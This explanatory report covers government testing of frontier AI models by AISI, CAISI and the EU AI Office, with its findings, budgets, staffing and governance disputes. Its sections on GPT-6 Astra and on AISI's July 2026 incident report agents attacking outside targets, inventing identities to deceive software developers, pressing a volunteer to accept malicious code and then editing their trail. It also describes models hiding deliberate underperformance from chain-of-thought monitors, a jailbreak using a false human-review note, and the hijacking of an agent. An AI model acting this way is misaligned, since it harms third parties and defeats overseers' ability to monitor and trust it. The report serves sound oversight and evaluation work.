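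With good evidence, the government in the opening example might reasonably have written: "In June we tested the version with this fingerprint, with its safeguards off and after further training on similar tasks. We allowed it 50 million tokens per attempt. It failed in all 100 independent attempts to take over our practice network. We therefore think its success rate on that network with these methods is below about 3%, unless it recognised the test and held back."

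The 3% comes from the 3/*n* rule and accounts only for chance, not for other ways the test could be wrong. The government would also need to say when it would test again. New training by the developer is one clear reason to retest. A fall in token prices is another, because an ordinary criminal could then afford many more tokens than the testers used in June.

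## What has government testing found, and has it changed releases?

Most of what governments have learned from testing frontier models is not public. AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025 but had shared the results mainly with other parts of government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and has published only a few, several of them on Chinese models. The public record therefore contains only what the testers chose to publish, and it is a better guide to AI's rate of progress than to the safety of any particular American product.

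### AISI's first public results

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI usually ran each task ten times per model. The best models completed half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could do any of the tasks that normally require ten years' experience. The length of the tasks that models could complete half the time was doubling at least every eight months.

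These figures were soon out of date. The models in the report did poorly on the second and third of nine stages in one simulated network, but by April 2026 Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of a different network, The Last Ones. By May, AISI was reporting that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. It had not listed a second edition of the Trends Report by late October.

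In biology, experts scored 38% and the best models did up to 60% better, or about 61%. AISI also asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because these are odds, the model group was less than 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have.

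AISI also ran studies in real laboratories, because writing instructions is easier than following them. It reported that novices using a model could succeed at hard tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because careful people may both ask more questions and do better laboratory work.

AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, meaning a method that gets past the safeguards for many different harmful requests. But some jailbreaks had become much harder to find. An expert needed ten minutes to break the biological safeguards of one leading system, and more than seven hours to break those of another released six months later. Safeguards on other systems, and against other kinds of harmful request, remained easy to break. General ability explained less than 10% of the variation in how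 well models resisted attacks, and AISI thought the effort a company put into its defences mattered much more.

The report doesn't name the models, so customers can't find out which one took ten minutes to break, and outsiders can't compare AISI's findings with the developer's own. AISI also warned that it might be underestimating what models could do, because it often couldn't train them further and didn't give them as much computing power as possible.

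### Open-weight models

Governments can publish much more freely about open-weight models, because they don't need to stay on good terms with the developer to test its next model. Once the weights are out, testers make all the decisions about testing themselves, and other researchers can download the same weights and check the results, at least on public tests.

In 2025 CAISI published its first evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned that their security weaknesses and censorship could put users at risk. It then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that November. NIST called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put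 it about eight months behind the frontier.

AISI got a smaller figure for the same model. In July 2026, its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. But on The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had never been the leading model for hacking.

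The two agencies don't necessarily disagree, because CAISI combined results from several fields while AISI tested only hacking. Even within hacking, the gap depended on whether the model had to do one short task or keep going through a long attack. An estimate of how many months behind a model is doesn't mean much without the list of tasks used to measure it.

AISI limited its short tasks to 2.5 million tokens, which is low enough to hide much of what newer models can do. When it repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed ones. A harder problem is that those closed models all came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which showed a jump in hacking skill in April. Officials therefore can't use the finding that open models had been four to seven months behind to predict when one will match those two. AISI also made no special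 effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

A different concern about CAISI's reports is that CAISI has some interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones, since part of its job is to help the government understand what NIST calls "the state of international AI competition". It has also published few comparable reports on American models. Readers should look carefully at which comparisons it chose, though this doesn't make its measurements wrong.

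CAISI's 2025 report listed cost among DeepSeek's weaknesses, but that finding is a poor guide to the cost of Chinese models now. In 2026 AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5. On tasks that both models always solved, the average costs were $0.28 and $12.50. The later result doesn't refute the earlier one, because the agencies tested different DeepSeek models and AISI used advertised prices rather than its actual bills.

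The British and American agencies jointly tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the company's own deadline for releasing the weights. Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

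The agencies also used ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Some of that lead may come from memory. When GPT-6 Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench, OpenAI warned that the model might have learned about the old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and exploited a different one from memory instead. Kimi K3 could have learned about the same flaws, though, and it was also well behind on The Last Ones, which AISI built itself.

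The test of Kimi K3 was less independent than the others because the model's weights had not yet been released. The agencies said the model's hosting limited which tests they could run, and CAISI based its overall estimate of the model's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. But the agencies published their results while Moonshot could still have withheld the weights, though neither agency had the power to make it do so.

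### Flaws that developers fixed

The clearest effects of government testing are repairs to safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that could use websites on a customer's behalf. By combining the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, CAISI took control of the computer session in about half of its attempts. An attacker with that control could have impersonated the customer on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had seen the product before its launch but found the flaws afterwards, so its work made the product safer without delaying its release.

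AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI said it responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by retraining its filters or changing how it enforced its rules.

Anthropic let both agencies attack several versions of its safety classifiers. They found they could get past an early version with a false note saying a human had already reviewed the material. They also found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations. Anthropic said this led it to redesign the system instead of just blocking that jailbreak. On 13 September 2025, AISI published its own post about its work with the two companies.

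These accounts are believable, because a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product. But the companies chose which flaws to describe, and usually described them only after fixing them. Nobody has published a list of everything the agencies reported, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings the companies rejected. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that AISI's work also helps companies decide how to release their models, but it doesn't name any such decision.

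### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The US government changed two releases in June 2026, but there is no public evidence that a bad result in a government test prompted either change.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw both models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The concern turned out to come from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

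According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same flaws, and all eight it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the government took a product off the market over a capability customers could already get elsewhere. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

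CAISI became involved after the withdrawal. It reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic said that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The only public account of that verdict is Anthropic's. If the verdict covers the old safeguards too, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that had alarmed the rest of the government.

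Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. An executive order issued four weeks earlier had ruled out using its framework to require approval of new models, but the government could require approval of Fable 5 because it was using export controls. CAISI's review became part of the process for returning the model to the market.

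On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, because the government had asked for a staggered launch that allowed time for safety evaluations first. Sam Altman told employees in a memo that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the trouble over Fable 5.

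In this case, testing delayed general access, but the delay began before the results were in and would have happened whatever they were. There is no public case of a test result stopping a launch. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the agencies keep most of their findings private and a company that postponed a model after a bad result would have little reason to announce it.

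### Comparing AISI's findings with the developers'

GPT-6 Astra offers the best chance to compare a government's findings with a developer's, because OpenAI published AISI's results alongside its own when it released the model on 3 September 2026. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning more likely to act as people intended. AISI found a situation in which Astra behaved badly.

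In one OpenAI test, models attempted extremely difficult hacking problems. OpenAI had hidden a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the models were not supposed to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did.

AISI also gave Astra difficult hacking problems in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet and the people on it, so nobody could be harmed. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went beyond its task and acted against outside targets. Some of these actions were supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people's programs rely on. In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive the software's developers. When AISI made it clearer that the internet was off limits, Astra acted against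 outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs.

That drop suggests that Astra usually obeys a stated rule but is less reliable at working out an unstated one. This can't be the whole explanation, since Astra passed OpenAI's hidden-answer test, which also involved an unstated rule. OpenAI acknowledged that its test covered only two planted systems and provided little evidence about other situations. On 9 September it added a more general warning that finding no failures in its tests did not show that the model was reliable elsewhere.

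On 28 September AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's own tests had found Astra better overall, so a government that had read only those results would have missed this exception.

AISI's result has a serious weakness of its own, because Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the 12% would be much less worrying. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results. AISI noted that in earlier real incidents, other companies' models had done harm after wrongly concluding that part of their surroundings was simulated. It also found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

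The two organisations agreed more closely about how hard Astra would be to monitor. Both found that it was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. In AISI's test, it followed instructions about its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for the older model. AISI also found that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with less than 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems before.

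AISI also found that in long hacking simulations, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries OpenAI shows ordinary users were missing. AISI planned to use these summaries to monitor its own tests. The fault matters to anyone outside OpenAI, but the company's own monitors wouldn't have had this problem because they read the full chain of thought.

OpenAI went further than AISI on other questions. It tested directly whether Astra could evade monitors, while AISI ran out of time for its tests of Astra as an agent and made no claim about whether the model would escape detection. OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to hide deliberate underperformance on questions about dangerous knowledge. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberately wrong answers but less than 11% of Astra's. AISI's tests could not have produced this result, which was damaging for OpenAI to publish.

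A government can also compare rival companies' models under the same conditions, which a developer can rarely do because its competitors don't give it versions with the safeguards off. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, stressing the model's unusual hacking ability. AISI then found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives* took this as a sign that such skills were spreading across the leading models, but still treated Anthropic's warning as real. For officials deciding how quickly to strengthen hospitals' or banks' defences, the GPT-5.5 result was more useful than another score for Mythos Preview, because restricting one company's model would not have kept the ability out of reach for long.

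## What people, money and secure facilities does a testing body need?

Britain spends far more on testing frontier models than the United States does, although American companies build most of them. Britain's AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million a year (about $88 million) and has more than 100 technical staff. Congress allotted CAISI $10 million for the 2026 financial year, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI work, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the money available that year at about $15 million because it also counts part of a loan from a federal technology fund. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* says the administration's AI Action Plan gave the centre 17 tasks, so the $10 million comes to less than $600,000 for each.

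The EU's AI Office has more staff than either, but most of them don't work on the dangers of frontier models. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office had more than 140 staff before its powers began in August 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* describes about 40 new contract posts in two of the office's units, which probably include the same 38 people.

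| | AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical staff** | More than 100 (June 2026) | Six small teams, no headcount given (September 2026) | More than 40 in the safety unit, mostly technical (mid-2026), with 38 more posts for the office announced in July |
| **Budget** | £66m a year (June 2026) | $10m from Congress, about $15m with the loan (2026 financial year) | €46.5m, period not stated (reported in 2025) |
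| **Computing power** | Priority access to public computers worth over £1.5bn (June 2026) | No total given | Secure test environments still being built (2026) |
| **Security clearances** | Number not stated; some staff come from the intelligence agencies | US citizenship required; number of clearances not stated (September 2026) | Number not stated |
| **Legal form** | Research organisation inside a government department | Research unit reporting to the director of NIST | Part of the European Commission |

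The budget figure for the AI Office is the weakest in the table. It comes from a think tank, the Center for Future Generations, as reported in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and it covers much more than testing. AISI's £1.5 billion is the value of a national computing programme that AISI shares with other researchers, although AISI has priority.

Pour Demain, another think tank, recommended that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as Christoph reported. Counting the new posts, the office as a whole already has more than 160 positions. But even if all 38 recruits joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 people, half of what Pour Demain recommended.

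The Trump administration has asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). The Institute for Progress thinks $26 million would pay for basic evaluations and standards, and that doing everything in the action plan would cost at least $84 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre with its own high-security computers. It would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, so secure facilities could cost more at the start than a full year of staff and testing.

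### Scarce skills and government pay

A testing body needs software engineers to build the tests, machine learning researchers to get the best performance from a model, and statisticians to interpret the scores. It also needs specialists in each danger it tests for, such as penetration testers and virologists with laboratory experience. Governments already employ many of the weapons experts. The Institute for Progress expects CAISI to develop its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with the departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which employ such experts.

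The machine learning researchers are harder to recruit because the companies whose models they would test want them too. People who combine two of these skills must be rarer still. A virologist can tell whether a model's laboratory advice would work, but may not notice that the model failed a question because of a badly written prompt. An engineer may have the opposite problem. Christoph says the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even thinner than the AI Office's small team.

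The ordinary US federal pay scale in Washington topped out at $195,200 in 2025. The Institute for Progress thinks CAISI would have to pay senior researchers and team leaders more than that to compete with industry, and notes that special hiring rules would allow this. The institute estimates that each technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year in total, including benefits, buildings and support. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million would pay for at most 28 people, with nothing left for computers or contractors.

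AISI shows that a government can recruit such people quickly. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, the responsible department had one AI researcher. By May 2024, AISI reported that it had more than 30. Transformer attributes this partly to the institute being designed to avoid much of the usual bureaucracy. AISI also hired well-known people early, which gave researchers who care about whom they work with a reason to join. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led OpenAI's governance team.

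The work can make up for some of the difference in pay. AISI's staff can examine unreleased models from several rival companies, which no single company can offer. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* profiled Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who went to AISI after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. He leads a team that attacks models' safeguards. CAISI, by contrast, employs only US citizens, which makes classified work easier but excludes many of the world's AI researchers.

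Testers recruited from the laboratories may be judging former colleagues or hoping to work for the company later. A government can reduce this conflict of interest by barring them from testing their former employer's models for a time. But a body that refused to hire anyone from the laboratories would lose many of the people who best understand how the models work.

### What turnover costs

CAISI has had particular trouble keeping its leaders. It hired a director in April 2026, and the administration fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been running the centre since then, according to the Associated Press. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said problems coordinating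 with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. The move might speed up decisions, but it would take three experienced people out of a small organisation that, at the end of September, was not hiring for any of its six teams.

Suppose one engineer leaves a team of five. The post is empty for four months, and the replacement works at half speed for the first six. The team loses seven months of one person's work, or about 12% of its annual total. The loss is worse if only that engineer knew why last year's scores weren't comparable with this year's, or whom to call at a company when its server failed. Those contacts are especially important in a voluntary system, because the company doesn't have to respond.

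Public bodies can also lose staff to each other. At least two AI Office staff moved to AISI in 2025, according to Transformer. Their departure weakened the EU but, unlike a move to a developer, kept their skills in public service.

### What one evaluation costs

Suppose a government has a month to test a new model's hacking skills and safeguards. It already has 100 short hacking tasks and two simulated company networks. An employee costs $350,000 a year, or $200 an hour over 1,750 working hours. For simplicity, the example uses the same hourly rate for everyone else. A run of a short task costs $10, as in AISI's study with Irregular. An attempt at a simulated network costs $100, slightly more than AISI's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

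| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scored runs of short tasks | 100 tasks × 10 runs × $10 | $10,000 |
| Scored runs of simulated networks | 2 networks × 10 runs × $100 | $2,000 |
| Trial runs to find the best prompts and settings | Five times the cost of the scored runs | $60,000 |
| Evaluators | 8 people × 160 hours × $200 | $256,000 |
| Outside specialists attacking the safeguards | 10 people × 40 hours × $200 | $80,000 |
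| People attempting the same tasks, for comparison | 1,020 hours × $200 | $204,000 |
| **Total** | | **$612,000** |

The 1,020-hour estimate is based on three people attempting each short task, taking three hours on average, and three people spending 20 hours on each network. People account for 88% of the total cost, including 42% for the evaluators. Running the model accounts for the other 12%, most of it spent before the scored test begins. The Institute for Progress's formula gives a similar split for CAISI as a whole, with about 7% of the budget going to computing and about 85% to staff and overheads.

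The table leaves out the cost of writing the tasks. If each took 40 hours to write and check, 100 of them would cost $800,000, more than the whole campaign. Using them on ten models would reduce that to $80,000 per model. The comparison with people can be reused as well, so a second campaign with the same tasks would cost $408,000.

The Institute for Progress expects tests to last many years before they need major updates. That seems optimistic for hacking, given how quickly models have improved on AISI's tasks. A test that every new model passes can no longer show which is more dangerous, so the government has to pay for a harder one.

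Longer tasks could also make computing the largest expense. An agent can use billions of tokens on a task that would take a person a week, and even one billion costs about $850 at Opus 4.5's prices. At that price, running 100 such tasks ten times each would cost $850,000, and the trial runs would bring the computing bill to about $5 million, half of CAISI's annual funding from Congress. Having three people spend 40 hours on each task would add $2.4 million. AISI acknowledged in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

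Governments can save money by running fewer long tasks, or by stopping early when the result is clear. They can also ask the developer for free use of the model, as the outside investigators at OpenAI did in the summer. But a developer that pays for the tokens has some control over how many the testers get. A government that wants to decide when to stop testing should be able to pay for extra runs.

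CAISI's evaluations must usually be smaller than the one in the table. At that price, the 40 or more it had completed by May 2026 would have cost over $24 million, and it was also writing standards and advising other agencies. A small test, such as a week of automated runs, may be enough for a minor update. But the number of evaluations is a poor guide to how thoroughly a government has examined the models that matter most.

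### AISI's incident in July 2026

A government that tests dangerous abilities also has to keep the tests from hurting anyone. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an AI agent in a hacking test had been acting against real people and organisations. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

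The test compared a new simulated network with an older one, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI counted 19 actions that went beyond the task, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

The most serious incident was an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several identities and used them to press a project volunteer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people and left instructions that other agents in the test later found and used. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

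The models misbehaved in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, but the rate differed widely between them. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). Neither rate reliably predicts what the models would do elsewhere. Most of the actions came from a single long effort by one agent, and later agents picked up what it had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

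AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, as was common practice in such tests. In July the agents went out through that internet connection. They did not break out of their sealed test environment, a kind of escape that AISI had published a test for in March, and they did not attack AISI's own systems.

Some of the task instructions also contained a mistake that made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. This can't be the full explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when their instructions were correct. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders, because that had seemed unnecessary with models trained to behave well. AISI also had no system for monitoring the runs in real time. Its general security monitoring caught the traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.

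AISI acknowledged that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. A testing body can't easily avoid this mistake entirely, because it often learns how capable a model is only by running the test. It can reduce the risk by starting each new model in a closed environment and allowing internet access only after looking at the first results.

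### The pause and the repairs

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. On 1 October, about nine weeks after the discovery, it reported that it could resume most evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Several of its teams had worked on the repairs, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. They made three changes:

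- **Internet access.** Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, and the simulated networks have finer controls on what it can reach.
- **Monitoring.** A system watches each test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- **Design.** Staff plan each test on the assumption that the agent may go beyond its task, and check that the task can be solved in the intended way.

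AISI described this as a first phase. It did not stop all testing in the meantime, and examined GPT-6 Astra before that model's release on 3 September. But if a developer launches a dangerous model during a nine-week pause like this, the government may have to rely on somebody else's results.

Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for several weeks after Claude models got into other organisations' systems. It blamed the incidents on a badly configured test environment run by another firm. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, it then built a filter that blocks an agent's attempt to escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work. AISI gives its technical staff as "100+", so a public body of that size could not respond on the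 same scale without stopping most of its other work.

Keeping one person on duty to watch the tests day and night for the 20 working days in the budget example would take 480 hours and cost $96,000, raising the total by 16%. An automated monitor would be cheaper to run, but somebody would have to build it and respond to its alarms at any hour.

A testing body also has to protect its secret tasks and its records, which may contain working methods of attack. If it keeps a copy of a closed model's weights or uses classified questions, it needs isolated computers in a secure building and staff cleared to use them.

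### Realistic tests and safe ones

A human attacker can go online to download tools, look up a target and write to its employees. If an AI agent can't do any of these things during a test, it may score low only because the testers restricted it. But if it can write to anyone, it may contact people who never agreed to take part in the test.

A government can separate these uses of the internet. AISI had opened the connection so that agents could download tools. It could instead have put copies of the tools on a local server, or let the agents fetch files from approved sites but not post anything. Either restriction would have prevented most of what happened in July, with little effect on the test. The results would understate the ability of an agent that does well by searching widely, but the testers could measure that ability separately with a saved copy of part of the web.

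The ability to deceive people is harder to test safely. Paid volunteers can play the employees of an invented company, but they must know that someone may try to trick them, which makes them more suspicious than real employees would be. Testers can also have other AI models play these roles, but the model under test may notice the simulation, as Astra sometimes did.

Clear instructions help, but they don't always stop a model from acting against outside targets. After AISI told Astra more plainly that the internet was off limits, the model still did so in 2 of 500 runs. At that rate, it would happen in about 24 of the roughly 6,000 runs, including trial runs, that the campaign in the budget example would involve. Instructions can also distort the measurement, because a criminal would not tell the model to leave other people alone.

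A sensible approach is to run most attempts in a closed environment and a few over a connection with a monitor that can block actions before they take effect. The testers should count blocked attempts separately. An agent that the monitor stopped before it reached a real target has not completed the task, but recording the attempt as an ordinary failure would hide the most worrying result of the test.

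### Sharing the work between countries

Few countries could afford all this alone, and AISI has been making agreements to share it. In 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange experts. AISI made an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026 and issued a joint statement with Germany in June. When Britain lost early access to new American models in September, an AISI spokesperson told Kelly that these risks cross borders and that "no country can tackle them alone".

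Countries save the most by sharing reusable work. In the budget example, writing the short tasks and having people attempt them would cost about $1 million. Five countries working separately would spend $5 million in total, but if they shared the results, each would pay $200,000. Sharing also saves time. If five governments each wanted 20 working days with a model, one after another, the developer would have to wait 100 working days to release it. The developer could give all five access at once, but its engineers would then have to support five teams in the busiest weeks before a launch.

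However, countries that shared tasks would also share the mistakes in them. If a task has a faulty answer, every government that uses it gets the same wrong result. Separate tests can expose such problems, or at least show how much the results depend on the choice of tasks. An official who had seen only CAISI's or only AISI's estimate of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind the frontier might have trusted it too much. Wider sharing also gives more people the chance to leak the secret tasks.

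Governments will not pool everything. An intelligence agency may refuse to show even a close ally a test question that reveals what it knows about a weapons programme. The country that hosts the developers can also cut off other countries' access to the models, as the White House briefly did in September. A joint testing centre in Washington would not have helped Britain that month, and a centre elsewhere would still have needed access to the models.

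Depending on a single centre would also be risky, because it might have to stop work. When AISI paused its most dangerous tests, CAISI and others could in principle carry on. If they had all used the same computers and the same rules on internet access, one incident could have stopped them all.

Europe already has a form of pooling, since the AI Office acts for all 27 EU countries. The office has a legal right of access that AISI lacks, while AISI has more technical staff than the office's safety unit. They could help each other a lot by exchanging methods and staff, though EU confidentiality rules would limit what the office could tell AISI about a particular company's model.

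A full copy of AISI would be poor value for a smaller country. The country could instead use its partners' tasks and software and keep a team of about ten. At the American rate, that team would cost $3.5 million a year. It could test open-weight models itself, check the transcripts behind a partner's findings, and add tests in the country's own language or for its power grid. The team could not replace a partner that withdrew, but it would give the government its own staff who could judge whether a reassuring report was based on enough test runs.

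## Who should run the tests, and who checks the testers?

A government test can be free of the developer's influence and still go wrong. Officials may set a bad threshold, misread the results, or keep quiet about them for political reasons. A government can lower these risks by giving four jobs to different people:

1. setting the standard, which means choosing the tasks and the score that counts as dangerous;
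2. running the test;
3. deciding what follows, such as a delay, a public warning or nothing at all;
4. reviewing the testers' work.

Suppose an agency classifies a model as dangerous if it solves at least 42 of 50 capture-the-flag tasks, but ten of the tasks are impossible to solve because of mistakes in them. No model can score more than 40, so the agency will never classify any model as dangerous, and outsiders will see only reassuring results. A reviewer who asked skilled people to attempt all 50 tasks would soon notice the problem.

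A different danger arises if the same official sets the threshold and decides about each model. If a politically important company's model captures 43 flags, the official could quietly raise the threshold to 45 so that the model stays below it. This is much harder if someone else has already written the threshold down and keeps the record. But dividing the jobs takes more time and staff, and governments are short of people who can do any of them.

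### The four jobs in the United States

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director helps set the classified threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside it has both the expertise and the opportunity to catch mistakes. The director must consult other officials, but all of them work for the president, and none has the job of checking the result.

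*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office (GAO) no role. GAO was able to test four chatbots in the spring by using them as a customer would, but it can't check a classified threshold that way.

The least clear question is who decides what happens after a test. Officially, the developer still decides when to release its model. In June, however, the government got Fable 5 withdrawn, and OpenAI waited for the government's approval before releasing GPT-5.6 widely. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the president has in effect taken control of releases without a law from Congress. It describes a hypothetical administration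 that secretly gives a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee.

This example is hypothetical, and the centre accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the worry extends beyond the president's opponents on the left. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the review process against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

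The Center for American Progress would let the government restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, a right to challenge the decision in court and perhaps a congressional power to overrule it. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish its criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access to models. Published criteria wouldn't prevent favouritism, but they would give a rejected hospital or bank a basis for an appeal.

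OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power the testers should have. In June OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate every frontier model before release but have no power to block it. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, observes that this requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's ability to finish on time. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. Because test results would have more force under Anthropic's proposal, a mistaken or politically motivated result would do more harm, which makes an independent reviewer more necessary.

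### The secret framework

The administration finished its framework for reviewing models in August but refused to disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). In September, a coalition from the left and right asked the administration to publish it. By then the large companies had read the framework but most open-source developers had not, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework currently leaves out open models, but developers who haven't read it can't plan for changes to its rules.

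The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions*, and there has been no sign of its release since. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records under the freedom of information law. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the group received 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Hickok had written that the public could not use such requests to learn about the tests, and so far she has been almost entirely right.

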